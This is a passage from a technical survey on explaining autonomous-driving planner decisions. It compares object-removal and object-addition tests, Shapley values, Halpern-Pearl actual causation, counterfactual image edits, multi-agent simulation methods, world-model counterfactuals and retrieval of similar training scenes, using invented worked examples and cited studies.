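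They conclude that the influence of these objects bypasses the last token. This is possible because the action expert can use what the language model computed from the whole image and text. If so, an engineer who monitored only that token would miss objects that affect the driving. However, sampling noise could also put removals in this group, since it can change the trajectory without changing anything at that token.

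The same uncertainty affects their finding that the action expert amplifies small differences, typically by a factor of about 50 to 100 and sometimes by more than 1,000. If the expert's random starting numbers differed between the two runs, its internal values would differ too, even with identical images. Dividing that difference by a tiny change at the hand-over would give a very large factor. Repeating the comparison on two runs of the unedited image would show how much of the amplification comes from the object.

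## When several objects share the cause

Removing objects one at a time can give every object in a scene a score of zero, even when the vehicle braked because of them. Adding objects one at a time to an empty road avoids that error but introduces another. Two invented cases, each with two cars, show both problems.

### Two cars that each suffice, and two that only work together

In the first case, the ego vehicle is about to turn left, but two cars are crossing its path and either one is enough to make it stop. With one or both cars present, its plan differs from the plan for an empty road by an ADE of 6 metres. Removing either car alone doesn't change the plan, because the vehicle still has to stop for the other, so both cars score 0. Adding either car to an empty road changes the plan by 6 metres, so both score 6 on that test.

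In the second case, the road has two lanes in the ego vehicle's direction, with a slow car ahead and another car in the next lane. If only the slow car is present, the vehicle changes lanes and keeps its speed. If only the other car is present, the vehicle continues as before. With both present, it can't overtake, and its planned speed falls by 5 m/s. Removing either car restores the full 5 m/s, but adding either one by itself to an empty road leaves the speed unchanged.

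| Test | Two crossing cars | Slow car ahead and car in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one car | 0 m and 0 m | 5 m/s and 5 m/s |
| Add one car to an empty road | 6 m and 6 m | 0 m/s and 0 m/s |
| Shapley value | 3 m and 3 m | 2.5 m/s and 2.5 m/s |

All of these numbers are correct, because each test measures something different. Removal shows whether the plan would have been different without one car, given everything else in the scene. Addition shows whether a car would have changed the plan on its own. A Shapley value is a car's share of the total change. An engineer who wants to know what would have happened if the detector had missed one car needs the removal score. Addition may be more useful for working out what kinds of object the planner reacts to at all.

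Running both removal and addition on $n$ objects takes $2n+2$ plans, or 42 for a scene with 20 objects. If an object scores high on addition and zero on removal, other objects probably produce the same effect without it. An object that scores zero on addition and high on removal has an effect only in combination with others. The two tests together can still miss a cause. If any two of three objects are enough to stop the vehicle but one alone is not, all three score zero on both tests. The only sign of their effect is that the plan for the whole scene differs from the plan for an empty road.

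### How Shapley values divide the effect

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way of dividing the winnings of a game among players who had won them together. In driving, the players are the objects and the winnings are the change in the plan. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ objects, and let $v(S)$ be the change, compared with an empty road, when only the objects in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

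$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the difference object $i$ makes when the objects in $S$ are already there. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those objects come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average difference object $i$ makes over all possible orders of adding the objects to an empty road.

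With two objects there are only two orders, and each fraction equals ½. A crossing car that comes first changes the plan by 6 metres, and one that comes second changes it by nothing:

$$\phi = \tfrac12(6-0)+\tfrac12(6-6)=3.$$

In the second case, a car that comes first changes nothing and one that comes second takes 5 m/s off the speed:

$$\phi = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(5-0)=2.5.$$

The shares add up to the total change, 6 metres in one case and 5 m/s in the other. This is one of the properties set out in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025), which uses Shapley values to divide credit among learning agents that work together. Also, an object that never makes a difference gets zero, and objects that contribute equally get equal shares. Removal and addition scores don't always add up to the total. For the crossing cars,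 the removal scores add up to 0 metres and the addition scores to 12 metres, although the plan changed by 6 metres.

The red light and slow car in the running scene fall between the two extremes. In the earlier masking example, the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² with both present, 3.2 with only the light and 2 with only the car. Removing the light reduces braking by 2, and removing the car reduces it by 0.8. Adding each one alone increases braking by 3.2 for the light and 2 for the car. The Shapley values are 2.6 for the light and 1.4 for the car, matching the adjusted random-mask scores from the earlier example. The two methods agree here because only two objects affect the braking. With more objects, they can differ because random masks weight every combination of objects equally, whereas Shapley values give each size of combination the same total weight. Nearly empty and nearly full scenes therefore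 count for more in a Shapley value.

Shapley values don't show whether the two cars were interchangeable or both necessary, because each car gets half the total in both invented cases. They also shrink as more objects share the cause. If six pedestrians are crossing and any one of them would be enough to stop the vehicle, changing its path by the same 6 metres, each gets 1 metre. That is below the 1.5-metre noise floor that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used for PlanT 2.0's path, so a strict cut-off would dismiss all six.

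Using a distance for $v$ can also hide an effect. Suppose one car shifts the vehicle's planned path a metre to the left of its empty-road path, and adding a second car shifts the plan to a metre right of that path. Both plans are a metre from the original, so the second car appears to add nothing when it is added after the first, although it moved the plan by two metres. For braking, it would be safer to use the planned speed for $v$, because it distinguishes speeding up from slowing down.

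### The cost of trying every combination

An exact calculation needs a plan for every combination of objects, which takes up to $2^n$ model runs for $n$ objects. Ten objects take 1,024 runs and twenty take 1,048,576. Lusvarghi and colleagues report that the driving software Autoware needs about 160 milliseconds to plan one trajectory. At that rate, twenty objects would take nearly two days.

The usual remedy is to sample random orders. For each order, one adds the objects one by one and notes how much each changes the plan, then averages each object's results over all the orders. A hundred orders of twenty objects take at most about 2,000 runs, or a little over five minutes at Autoware's speed. In a single order, a crossing car from the first case scores either 6 or 0 metres, so the standard deviation is 3 metres. After 100 orders, the average has a standard error of 0.3 metres, which is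 accurate enough for most purposes. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of sampling, but part of the work still used only scenes with at most 24 road users to limit the computation.

Camera images make the problem worse because every combination needs its own edited image. The nuScenes frames in Panda and colleagues' inpainting study contained about 15 objects each. Removing 15 objects one at a time takes 15 edited images per frame, but removing every combination of them would take 32,767. Even the addition test is awkward with real images, because showing one car on an otherwise empty road means painting out everything else.

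### Adding cars to an empty junction

Lusvarghi and colleagues designed their relevance model to avoid the problem in the first case, which they illustrate with a left turn at a T-junction. They begin with a scene with no other road users and let Autoware plan a trajectory. They then add one car, let Autoware plan again, and use the ADE between the two plans as that car's relevance.

They describe the two cars as confounding each other's relevance. A confounder usually makes two things look linked when neither influences the other. Here, each car hides the other's influence, so overdetermination is a better term.

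Autoware needs the other car's future path. Lusvarghi and colleagues take the car's next ten seconds of movement from the traffic simulator and pass them straight to the planning software, so errors in detecting the car or predicting its movement don't affect the test. But the simulator moves the car through the original traffic, so the traffic removed from the test still has some influence on it. If the car slowed down behind another car in the original traffic, it will presumably still slow down in the test, where the road ahead of it is empty.

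They tested the cars in 10,000 simulated scenes at one junction, with 50 to 400 vehicles per square kilometre. The ADEs ranged from 0 to 10.4 metres. They then trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict the ADE without running Autoware. Its inputs were the ego vehicle's position, heading, speed and destination, and the other car's size, motion and expected path.

On the fifth of the data they held back for testing, the typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.5 metres and $R^2$ was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for 79% of the variation in ADE. These figures imply that guessing the average every time would have given an error of about 1.1 metres (the standard deviation of the ADEs), which the model roughly halves. An error of 0.5 metres matters little for a crossing car that changes the plan by 6 metres, but it matters more for deciding whether a car is relevant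 at all. Lusvarghi and colleagues count a car as relevant if its ADE is above zero, and a prediction of 0.3 metres could mean a slight effect or none.

The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, so it scores 30 cars in 27 milliseconds, while planning 30 new trajectories would take almost five seconds. This is fast enough to score imaginary cars too. Lusvarghi and colleagues divided the junction into squares of 2 by 2 metres, tried many imaginary cars in each, and mapped each square's highest score. When the ego vehicle went straight on at 50 km/h instead of 20, the relevant squares stayed in the same places but their scores rose. The squares behind the vehicle scored zero. Each map takes about a second to compute, and engineers could use it to decide where to focus the sensors before any car arrives.

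The method gives the right answer for the two crossing cars, since each makes the vehicle stop when added alone. It fails in the second invented case because neither the slow car nor the car in the next lane slows the vehicle on its own, so both would score zero on speed. The slow car might still get a positive ADE because the vehicle changes lanes to pass it, but that score would reflect a lane change that never happened. The fast model can't correct this because its inputs describe only one other car at a time.

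Lusvarghi and colleagues could not have encountered this case because their junction has one lane in each direction. They leave for future work the question of how objects affect each other's relevance. Traffic lights would raise another difficulty. If the "empty" scene includes a red light, the ego vehicle is already stopping, so adding the crossing cars may change nothing. If the scene omits the light, both cars get high scores. The scores therefore depend on someone's choice of which scene counts as empty.

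In their later attention study, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez went back to removing objects. Their example of two slow cars blocking both lanes is much like the second invented case, and removing objects correctly showed that both cars mattered. The same test would miss the two crossing cars that had led to the earlier method.

### Shapley values for objects in a picture

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, applied Shapley values to models that answer questions about images. Driving is one of the intended uses. PixelSHAP works in four steps:

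1. Find the objects in the image with a detector and outline them with a segmentation model.
2. Mask different combinations of objects.
3. Ask the model the same question about each masked image.
4. Turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use its similarity to the original answer as $v(S)$.

The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. It took about 15 to 74 seconds per image, depending mostly on the model's speed.

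To limit the number of model runs, PixelSHAP masks each object separately and then adds a sample of combinations. It borrows this approach from *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which scores the words in a text prompt. Goldshmidt reports that masking the items one at a time gives a correlation of 92% with exact Shapley values, and that PixelSHAP needs only slightly more runs than there are objects. But for the two crossing cars, masking one at a time gives each car a score of 0 when its exact value is 3, and the few extra combinations may not include the one with both cars hidden. Such mistakes would hardly affect the average correlation if joint causes are rare in the test images.

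For each everyday photograph in the main test, GPT-4o wrote a question and named the object someone would have to look at to answer it. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 60.6% of cases when explaining GPT-4o and in 67.5% when explaining Gemini 2.0 Flash. Choosing the object closest to the centre was right 37.5% of the time.

The mask's shape also mattered. A mask that follows the object's outline leaves a recognisable silhouette, and a rectangle may cover part of a neighbouring object. A rectangle with the neighbours' outlines left visible worked best. With GPT-4o it scored 60.6%, compared with 57.6% for exact outlines and 53.2% for plain rectangles.

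These figures measure agreement with what the question was about, which may differ from what influenced the answer. The only driving example in the results is a picture of a car crash with the objects coloured by importance, and none of the results come from a driving model that plans a trajectory. Using PixelSHAP on such a model would mean replacing the similarity between answers with a change in planned speed or path. That would probably be an improvement, because two sentences can be similar in wording and topic even when one is an instruction to stop and the other an instruction to go.

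### Attributing accuracy instead of the action

Traffic researchers had earlier applied Shapley values to models that forecast where a road user will go. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether such models use information about neighbouring people and vehicles, as their developers claimed. They defined $v(S)$ as the error between the forecast and the path the road user actually took, so a neighbour scored well only if including it made the forecast more accurate.

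The models represent the scene as a network of links between road users, so Makansi and colleagues could remove a neighbour by cutting its link, without putting anything in its place. For each dataset, they averaged the score of the highest-scoring neighbour in each scene. The average was close to zero in nuScenes and in two collections of mainly pedestrian traffic. A random neighbour copied from elsewhere did about as well as a real one. On nuScenes, the best forecast from a model called Trajectron++ had an average error of 0.49 with or without neighbours. On recordings of basketball games, where players constantly react to each other, leaving out the other players raised the error from 4.86 to 6.62. So the model could learn to use neighbours, but doing so apparently did little to improve its forecasts on the traffic data.

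Makansi and colleagues caution that a score near zero doesn't prove that a neighbour had no influence on the real road user. The model may have failed to learn that influence.

Jost and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer models and reached a different conclusion. Neighbours did affect the forecasts, but some improved them and many made them worse. On nuScenes, the best of ten forecasts by a model called QEANet had an average error of 1.05 metres with all neighbours included, 1.12 metres with none and 0.96 metres with only the helpful ones. The last figure overstates the benefit of keeping only helpful neighbours, because Jost and colleagues picked them after comparing the forecasts with the true path, which would lower the error even if each neighbour's effect were random. For two models trained on Waymo's recordings, keeping only the helpful neighbours made almost no difference,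 but removing all neighbours raised the error considerably, from 0.70 to 0.89 in one model.

Retraining produced a more worrying result. A single QEANet model gave consistent scores when rerun with different random numbers, but five models of the same design, trained on the same data, agreed on which neighbours were helpful only slightly more often than chance would predict. An attribution for one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next, even if both are equally accurate.

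Measuring the plan's accuracy can also lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring the planned action. If a parked truck makes a planner brake where a human driver would have carried on, the truck has a large effect on the planned speed but makes the plan less accurate. To explain why the car braked, $v(S)$ should be computed from the planned speed. Computing it from accuracy is better suited to finding out whether the model uses its information well.

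### Which objects count as causes

Removing a single object is a version of the but-for test used in law, which also fails when two causes are each sufficient. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event, that is meant to handle such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares two earlier versions with a third, using the example of a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either alone would have burned down the forest, the case is like that of the two crossing cars. If both were needed, it is like that of the slow car and the car in the next lane.

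| Version | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original and updated | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Modified | The two together are the cause, and each is part of it | Each is a cause |

The original and updated versions let us change other facts, with some restrictions, before applying the but-for test. If we suppose that nobody dropped the match, the fire depends on the lightning. The modified version only lets us hold other facts as they actually were. Since someone did drop the match, removing the lightning alone doesn't prevent the fire, and we have to remove both. A further condition excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

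The modified version suggests a practical search for a planner that takes a list of objects. The search removes each object, then each pair, then each group of three, and reports every group whose removal changes the action, unless removing only part of the group also changes it. Twenty objects make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Autoware would take about 30 seconds to test the pairs and three minutes to test the groups of three. Unlike Shapley values, the result distinguishes the two invented cases, because it lists the crossing cars as a pair and the other two cars individually. The search gets slow for larger groups, and Halpern proves that deciding whether something is a cause is computationally hard in general.

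Which objects count as causes also depends on how one describes the event. In the running scene, braking at 3.5 m/s² or more needs both the light and the slow car, so each is a cause. If the event is braking at 3 m/s² or more, only the light is a cause, since it is enough alone and the car is not. If the event is braking at 1.5 m/s² or more, either would have been enough alone, so the two together are the cause. Halpern makes the same point with two companies that pour different amounts of poison into a river. He notes that when only the larger amount was enough to kill the fish, courts would typically still want to hold the smaller polluter partly responsible.

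Sometimes two causes are each sufficient, but one acts first. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under the definition, only Suzy's throw is a cause, because one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Similarly, if a planner had an explicit rule to brake for the nearest obstacle, the nearer car would trigger the braking and the farther one would only be a backup. An engineer could confirm this by checking which obstacle the rule selected. A learned model may have no such step to inspect, and its plans alone might not reveal which car triggered the braking.

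## Changing what another road user does and simulating the result

Suppose that in the running example the light is green, the slow car has turned off, and the pedestrian steps off the kerb. The ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². If removing the pedestrian stops the braking, the pedestrian mattered, but that doesn't show whether the car braked because the pedestrian stepped out, as a passenger would say, or just because a pedestrian was there. To test this, the simulation can keep the pedestrian in the scene, waiting at the kerb. If the ego vehicle then brakes at 0.5 m/s², most of the original braking came from the pedestrian stepping out and a little came from having a person near the road.

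Other objects need similar care. Deleting a red light leaves a junction without a signal, where a model might slow down anyway, whereas turning the light green removes only the reason to stop. Raising the slow car's speed tests whether its slowness mattered, while deleting the car empties the lane. In an object list, such an edit means changing one or two numbers. But PlanT 2.0's list omits standing pedestrians, so keeping the pedestrian at the kerb would be the same as removing them.

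The direction of the change in the plan matters too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests that alter a pedestrian or the lighting in real camera frames and record whether the plan becomes more or less cautious. The lighting is a comparison, since a change in lighting is little reason to brake.

### The smallest edit that changes the decision

Editing a camera image takes an image generator, and someone has to choose among countless possible edits. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *OCTET*, leave the choice to a search for the smallest edit that changes the model's decision. It has three stages:

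1. Describe the image as 40 elliptical blobs, much like those Shi and colleagues later used. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, proportions and rotation, and a longer list for its appearance. An encoder makes a first guess, and an optimiser adjusts the blobs until the generator can turn them back into nearly the original picture.
2. Adjust the blobs again until the decision changes, with a penalty for every departure from the original values.
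3. Turn the adjusted blobs into a picture and compare it with the original.

Stage 1 also keeps the model's internal features close to those for the original image. Otherwise the reconstruction alone might change the decision. Stage 2 minimises

$$L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(z)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{40}\Big(\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^{q}\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^{q}\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $M$ is the model being explained and $y$ is the decision we want instead. The blobs $z$ consist of spatial values $\phi_k$ and appearance values $\psi_k$, and $q$ marks the originals. The first term is small when the model makes the new decision. The second adds up the absolute changes, which helps to keep the edit to a few objects. Moving one blob by 4 units costs the same as moving four blobs by 1 unit each. With squared changes, the single move would cost four times as much, so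 the search would tend to nudge everything slightly.

Zemni and colleagues tested the search on classifiers that predict from one image whether the vehicle could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The search changed the prediction in about 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the penalty $\lambda$. For moving forward and stopping, the edits changed the distance to the car in front and the state of its brake lights. For turning left, the absence of a continuous line on the road seemed crucial. *STEEX*, an earlier method from Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, kept the layout of the scene fixed, so it could change how a car looked but not move it.

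Users can also restrict the search to chosen blobs. In one image, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not predict "stop". Restricting the search to that car showed that the prediction would have changed if the car had been closer and its lights more distinct. Adding a second car with lit brake lights also produced "stop", which Zemni and colleagues found unexpected and worth investigating.

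This search produced the edits that helped people find the flaw in the right-turn classifier. People who saw them also correctly predicted the classifier's answers to new images 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for people who hadn't seen them and about 50% for guessing.

The high success rate is less impressive than the user study, because a search that follows the classifier's own gradients should find an edit that works for almost any decision. Several edits may also work for the same decision. Moving the car in front closer and brightening its brake lights might each be enough, and which edit counts as smaller depends on how the formula weighs distance against colour. It seems better to run the search separately for position and appearance and report both results.

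When either of two crossing cars would be enough to stop the vehicle, a search over several objects can move both, whereas removing objects one at a time cannot. But the search can't make a car in a still image go faster, because a blob has no speed. The tests also didn't include a model that plans a trajectory, although a planned speed could be set as the target. A newer method, *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models*, uses learned object "slots" and a diffusion model to try to change the right object while preserving the rest of the image.

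### Simulating a hundred alternative courses

Speeds and intentions only show up over time, so testing them takes a simulation. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called CEMA. They apply it to IGP2, a planner that predicts where nearby vehicles are heading and searches through manoeuvres such as changing lanes or giving way. To explain one of the ego vehicle's actions, CEMA works as follows:

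1. Roll the scene back to a moment before the action.
2. Simulate 100 alternative courses of the traffic from there. In each one, the other vehicles follow destinations and paths drawn at random from the planner's predictions, and the planner chooses what the ego vehicle does.
3. Record whether the ego vehicle took the action in question, and describe the vehicles with yes-or-no features, such as whether one slowed down, stopped or changed lanes.
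4. Fit a logistic regression, which predicts the ego vehicle's action from a weighted sum of the features, and rank the features by weight.

In an invented example, the pedestrian steps out in 40 of the 100 simulations, and the ego vehicle brakes in 38 of those. The pedestrian waits in the other 60, and the ego vehicle brakes in 12 of those for other reasons. The odds of braking are 38 to 2 when the pedestrian steps out and 12 to 48 when the pedestrian waits. If stepping out were the only feature, its weight would be the logarithm of the ratio of those odds, ln(19/0.25), or about 4.3. A feature that made no difference would get a weight of about zero.

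This is more informative than a correlation in recorded traffic. The simulator assigns behavior to road users at random, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments, so a hidden common cause is less of a problem. However, some features tend to occur together. If a car usually slows down before turning right, the regression has to split the weight between slowing and turning, and the split may mean little. CEMA also separates what happened before the ego vehicle's action from what happened during and after it. Later events are riskier to interpret in a simulator where other drivers react, because those drivers may have slowed down in response to the ego vehicle.

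Gyevnar and colleagues tested four simulated scenarios:

| What the ego vehicle did | The experts' explanation |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | The car ahead had cut in and was slowing down to turn right |
| Turned right at a junction without stopping | A car on the left had stopped to let oncoming traffic pass |
| Entered a roundabout without waiting | Another car was about to leave at the next exit |
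| Merged onto a main road without giving way | A car on that road was stopping to let it in |

The last scenario shows that removing an object can miss a cause entirely. Without the stopping car, nothing would be in the ego vehicle's way, so it would presumably still merge, and the stopping car would score close to zero. But when Gyevnar and colleagues asked what would happen if that car drove on, they found that the ego vehicle would slow down and give way.

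The CEMA paper reports that CEMA's causes agreed with the experts' explanations in all four scenarios, but it doesn't give an accuracy percentage. The experts were the designers of IGP2, two of whom also worked on CEMA. They knew how the planner works, so their explanations were well informed but hardly independent. Four scenarios is also a small sample, and IGP2 chooses among named manoeuvres, so it is easier to explain than a network that turns images into a trajectory.

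In broader robustness tests, Gyevnar and colleagues added traffic, up to 20 vehicles in the first scenario, and the relevant causes still ranked highest. Most of that scenario's 180 features were irrelevant. They also varied the number of simulations from 5 to 100, repeating each setting 50 times, and found the right causes even with few simulations.

Their other test made the predictions of the traffic less accurate. If the planner gives a manoeuvre a probability near zero, the simulations may never include it, so CEMA raises small probabilities with the formula

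$$\phi_i=\frac{\theta_i+\alpha}{1+d\alpha},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the original probability and $d$ is the number of alternatives. With two alternatives and the usual $\alpha$ of 0.1, a probability of 5% becomes 12.5%. At the largest value tested, about 32, the two alternatives become almost equally likely. The weights changed little even then. So the method tolerates wrong probabilities, but it could still fail if the planner never predicts the relevant behaviour at all. IGP2 predicts at most three distinct paths per vehicle, and no value of $\alpha$ adds a fourth.

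### Fitting a driver's priorities to one decision

IGP2 is software, so one can rerun it in a changed scene. Doing the same for a human driver requires a model of that driver. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, build one from a single decision. They assume the driver was trying to maximise a reward with five terms: changing lanes, keeping a two-second gap, driving faster, driving slower and avoiding a collision. The weights on these terms, plus a constant, are the driver's reward profile.

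To find the weights, the method simulates other actions the driver could have taken and measures how far each outcome is from what happened. An outcome at distance $d$ gets a target reward of $e^{-d}$. If the driver braked, for example, the distances might be 0.1 for simulated braking, 1.5 for holding speed and 3 for changing lanes, which gives targets of 0.90, 0.22 and 0.05. A linear regression then fits the weights to these targets.

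The method then computes two plans for this driver, one in the recorded situation and one in a copy where another driver kept doing what they were doing before. If the plans differ by more than a threshold, the other driver's action counts as a cause. In one recording, a car turned right at an intersection and the driver behind it accelerated. In the copy, the car went straight and the simulated driver slowed down. The fitted weights suggested that this driver wanted to keep both a certain speed and a safe gap.

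Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from German motorways. Each scene contained two cars close together in one lane, which they assumed influenced each other, and other cars they assumed were independent. With a threshold above zero, the method found at most 83.5% of the true links, and its best F1 score, which combines that share with precision, was 0.768. The method was much more precise than their earlier reward-based method, but another of their earlier methods had a higher F1 score. They didn't check which car influenced which, and nobody could confirm that the two drivers were reacting to each other.

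In one of Howard and colleagues' examples, the method detected an interaction that had probably happened, but the car veered off the road in both simulations. None of the five reward terms covered staying in lane. A score that counts only correct links would still count this example as a success. They also warn that when a reward term is missing, the regression may substitute another, and the simulated driver may then behave quite unlike the real one.

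Even when engineers can rerun the driving model itself, they may need stand-ins like this for the people around the vehicle.

### Three steps for changing the past

The computer scientist Judea Pearl described a three-step method for working out what would have happened in a particular case, such as how the ego vehicle would have acted if the pedestrian had waited two seconds before stepping out.

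1. **Infer the hidden state.** The recording shows when the pedestrian set off, how fast they walked and whether they looked up. From this we estimate things no camera records, such as whether they meant to cross and had noticed the car. We do the same for the other road users.
2. **Change one thing.** We delay the step by two seconds and leave the rest of what we inferred as it was.
3. **Predict forward.** We simulate the scene from there and let the driving model plan.

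Without the first step, the simulation could contain a different pedestrian and different traffic. Another car might cut in, and we might attribute its effect to the delay. CEMA rolls back to an earlier point and doesn't use the recording after it, so it is better suited to finding what tends to produce an action in such a situation than to reconstructing a particular event. Howard and colleagues do include the first step, since they infer the driver's priorities from what the driver did.

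In a simulator, one can save much of the hidden state instead of inferring it. *CounterPlay* (2026), which uses alternative courses to improve driving policies, describes restarting every branch from the same simulator state, with each agent's memory restored. The branches also share random draws, so less of the difference between them is due to chance.

A world model, which here means a network that generates the video a car's camera would record, has no such saved state. It usually receives the recent frames and a path for the ego vehicle. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that this input is insufficient. Given the video $H$ up to the moment of the change and the ego vehicle's new path $a'$, the model samples a video $Y$ from $p(Y\mid H,a')$. A counterfactual prediction must also use $F^+$, what the camera recorded afterwards,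 so the video should be sampled from $p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^+)$, the distribution of videos under the new path given what really happened. Suppose a pedestrian standing at a kerb stepped out in the recording, but pedestrians in that situation do so only 30% of the time. About 70% of the sampled videos will then show the pedestrian waiting, and each may look realistic despite differing from what the pedestrian did.

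Zhang and colleagues measured the problem in 186 short CARLA cases, such as a car emerging from a side street. They changed the ego vehicle's speed, not the other car's behaviour, and reran each scene to obtain the correct video. They also made a version without the event. A generated video scores 0 if it matches that version, 1 if it matches the correct video and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both. Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31.

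They then gave the models the missing evidence. Their method estimates the depth of every pixel in the recording, moves the pixels to where the camera would have seen them from the new path, and lets the world model fill the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. In a simpler version of the test, they varied where the evidence came from:

| Evidence | Vista, score | DrivingWorld, score | Vista, image difference | DrivingWorld, image difference |
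|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Same recording, matching moment | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Same recording, half a second earlier | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Similar event in another recording | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A similar event from another recording scored almost as well as the real one, and only its difference from the correct video showed that it was the wrong event. A generator used for attribution therefore has to preserve the specific car, place and time, not just produce a plausible car of the same kind.

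The moved pixels account for nearly all the gain in the score. They preserve what the other road users did but carry no information about why. We can therefore use them to delay the pedestrian while keeping a passing cyclist exactly as recorded, but not to work out what the cyclist would have done differently.

### When other road users react

Now suppose the slow car is back between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian. When the pedestrian steps out, the slow car brakes, and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² behind it. If we keep the pedestrian at the kerb but replay the slow car's recorded movement, the slow car still brakes, even though nobody has stepped out, and the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s². If we instead let the slow car react to the pedestrian staying at the kerb, it drives on and the ego vehicle doesn't brake.

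| Slow car in the changed scene | Ego vehicle's braking | Effect of the pedestrian's step |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its recorded movement | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Reacts to the pedestrian waiting | 0 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

Both effects are correct. The first is the step's direct contribution, given how the slow car moved, and the second also includes the step's influence through the slow car. An engineer checking whether the driving model responds to pedestrians would want the first, while an accident investigator would probably want the second. Running both tests shows how much of the effect passed through other road users, here 3 m/s².

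Zhang and colleagues avoid the issue by looking only one second ahead, which is about how long drivers take to react. They note that over longer periods, a pedestrian in their videos would keep walking even if the ego vehicle's slowing down would have made them stop. The same reasoning applies to edits of the recent past. If the pedestrian stepped out half a second before the ego vehicle planned its braking, the slow car's driver had hardly any time to respond, so replaying the recording should cause little error, but after three seconds the replay could be badly wrong.

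Newer world models are designed to make the surrounding traffic respond. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls a fault of replayed recordings the "ghost effect", and generates neighbouring vehicles that react according to a chosen style of behaviour. *ReactDrive* (2026) describes a test with five manoeuvres in each of 100 scenes per dataset. The other road users' movements could be checked against recordings only when the ego vehicle kept to its original path. For altered paths, the test relied on human preferences and an estimated collision rate. People can judge whether a reaction looks natural, but not whether that particular driver would have reacted that way.

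*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) warns that a model given another road user's future path can react to it in advance. If we specify the pedestrian's delayed step from the start, the simulated slow car might brake while the pedestrian is still standing at the kerb. Making the simulated drivers plan step by step, using only what has happened so far, prevents this, but they must replan often enough to respond in time.

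Even with the timing right, the result depends on the rules that the simulated people follow. *CRAFT* (2026), which simulates candidate plans to train driving models, uses a very simple rule in which nearby vehicles briefly continue their current action, then ease off the throttle and brake. That may be adequate for comparing plans over a short period. In our example, though, the slow car would brake even if the pedestrian waited, so the effect of the pedestrian's step would appear much smaller than 4 m/s². An attribution from such a simulation should be accompanied by a second run that uses a different model of the other drivers. If the two runs give 1 and 4 m/s², the report should state both figures.

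## Tracing a live decision to training scenes

Recordings of real traffic don't depend on rules that someone chose for simulated road users. Many driving models also learned from such recordings, so when the ego vehicle brakes at the crossing, an engineer can search those recordings for an explanation.

The engineer might look for training scenes that resemble the live one, estimate which training scenes made the model brake here, or compare recorded scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present. These methods are easy to confuse. A training scene can look almost identical to the live one without having affected the braking. Even if the engineer finds a scene that did affect it, they can't tell from that alone whether the model is responding to the pedestrian or to the red light.

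### Retrieving similar scenes

Retrieval takes three steps:

1. **Encode the scene.** A neural network turns the live scene into a list of numbers called an embedding. Engineers do the same for every training scene in advance.
2. **Find the nearest neighbours.** A search program measures the distance between the live embedding and each stored one, and returns the $K$ closest scenes.
3. **Compare the actions.** The engineer checks what the driver did in those scenes.

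If drivers braked in 46 of the 50 nearest scenes, braking is normal in that situation, but if they braked in only 3, the live decision to brake deserves a closer look. The distances to those scenes also matter, because the search always returns $K$ scenes, even if none closely resembles the live one.

The encoder determines which scenes count as similar. *RealDrive* (2025), which describes a planner that looks up past scenarios, takes its embeddings from a network with nearly the same design as the planning model. It does this because earlier embeddings focused on how road users interact, not on what matters for the ego vehicle's decision. The method averages the network's output over time to get one vector per scene and compares scenes by the Euclidean distance between their vectors.

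*Multimodal Scenario Similarity Search for Autonomous Driving* (Matuszka, Tamásy and Szolár, 2026) compared two video encoders with two methods that use the movements of surrounding road users. Of the movement-based methods, Exo-Trajectory matches the paths directly, while ScenarioFormer is a network trained by contrastive learning to place related examples closer together in an embedding and unrelated ones further apart. The movement-based methods did well on cut-ins, turns and queues, while the visual ones did best when appearance was informative. Combining the two types gave the best results overall.

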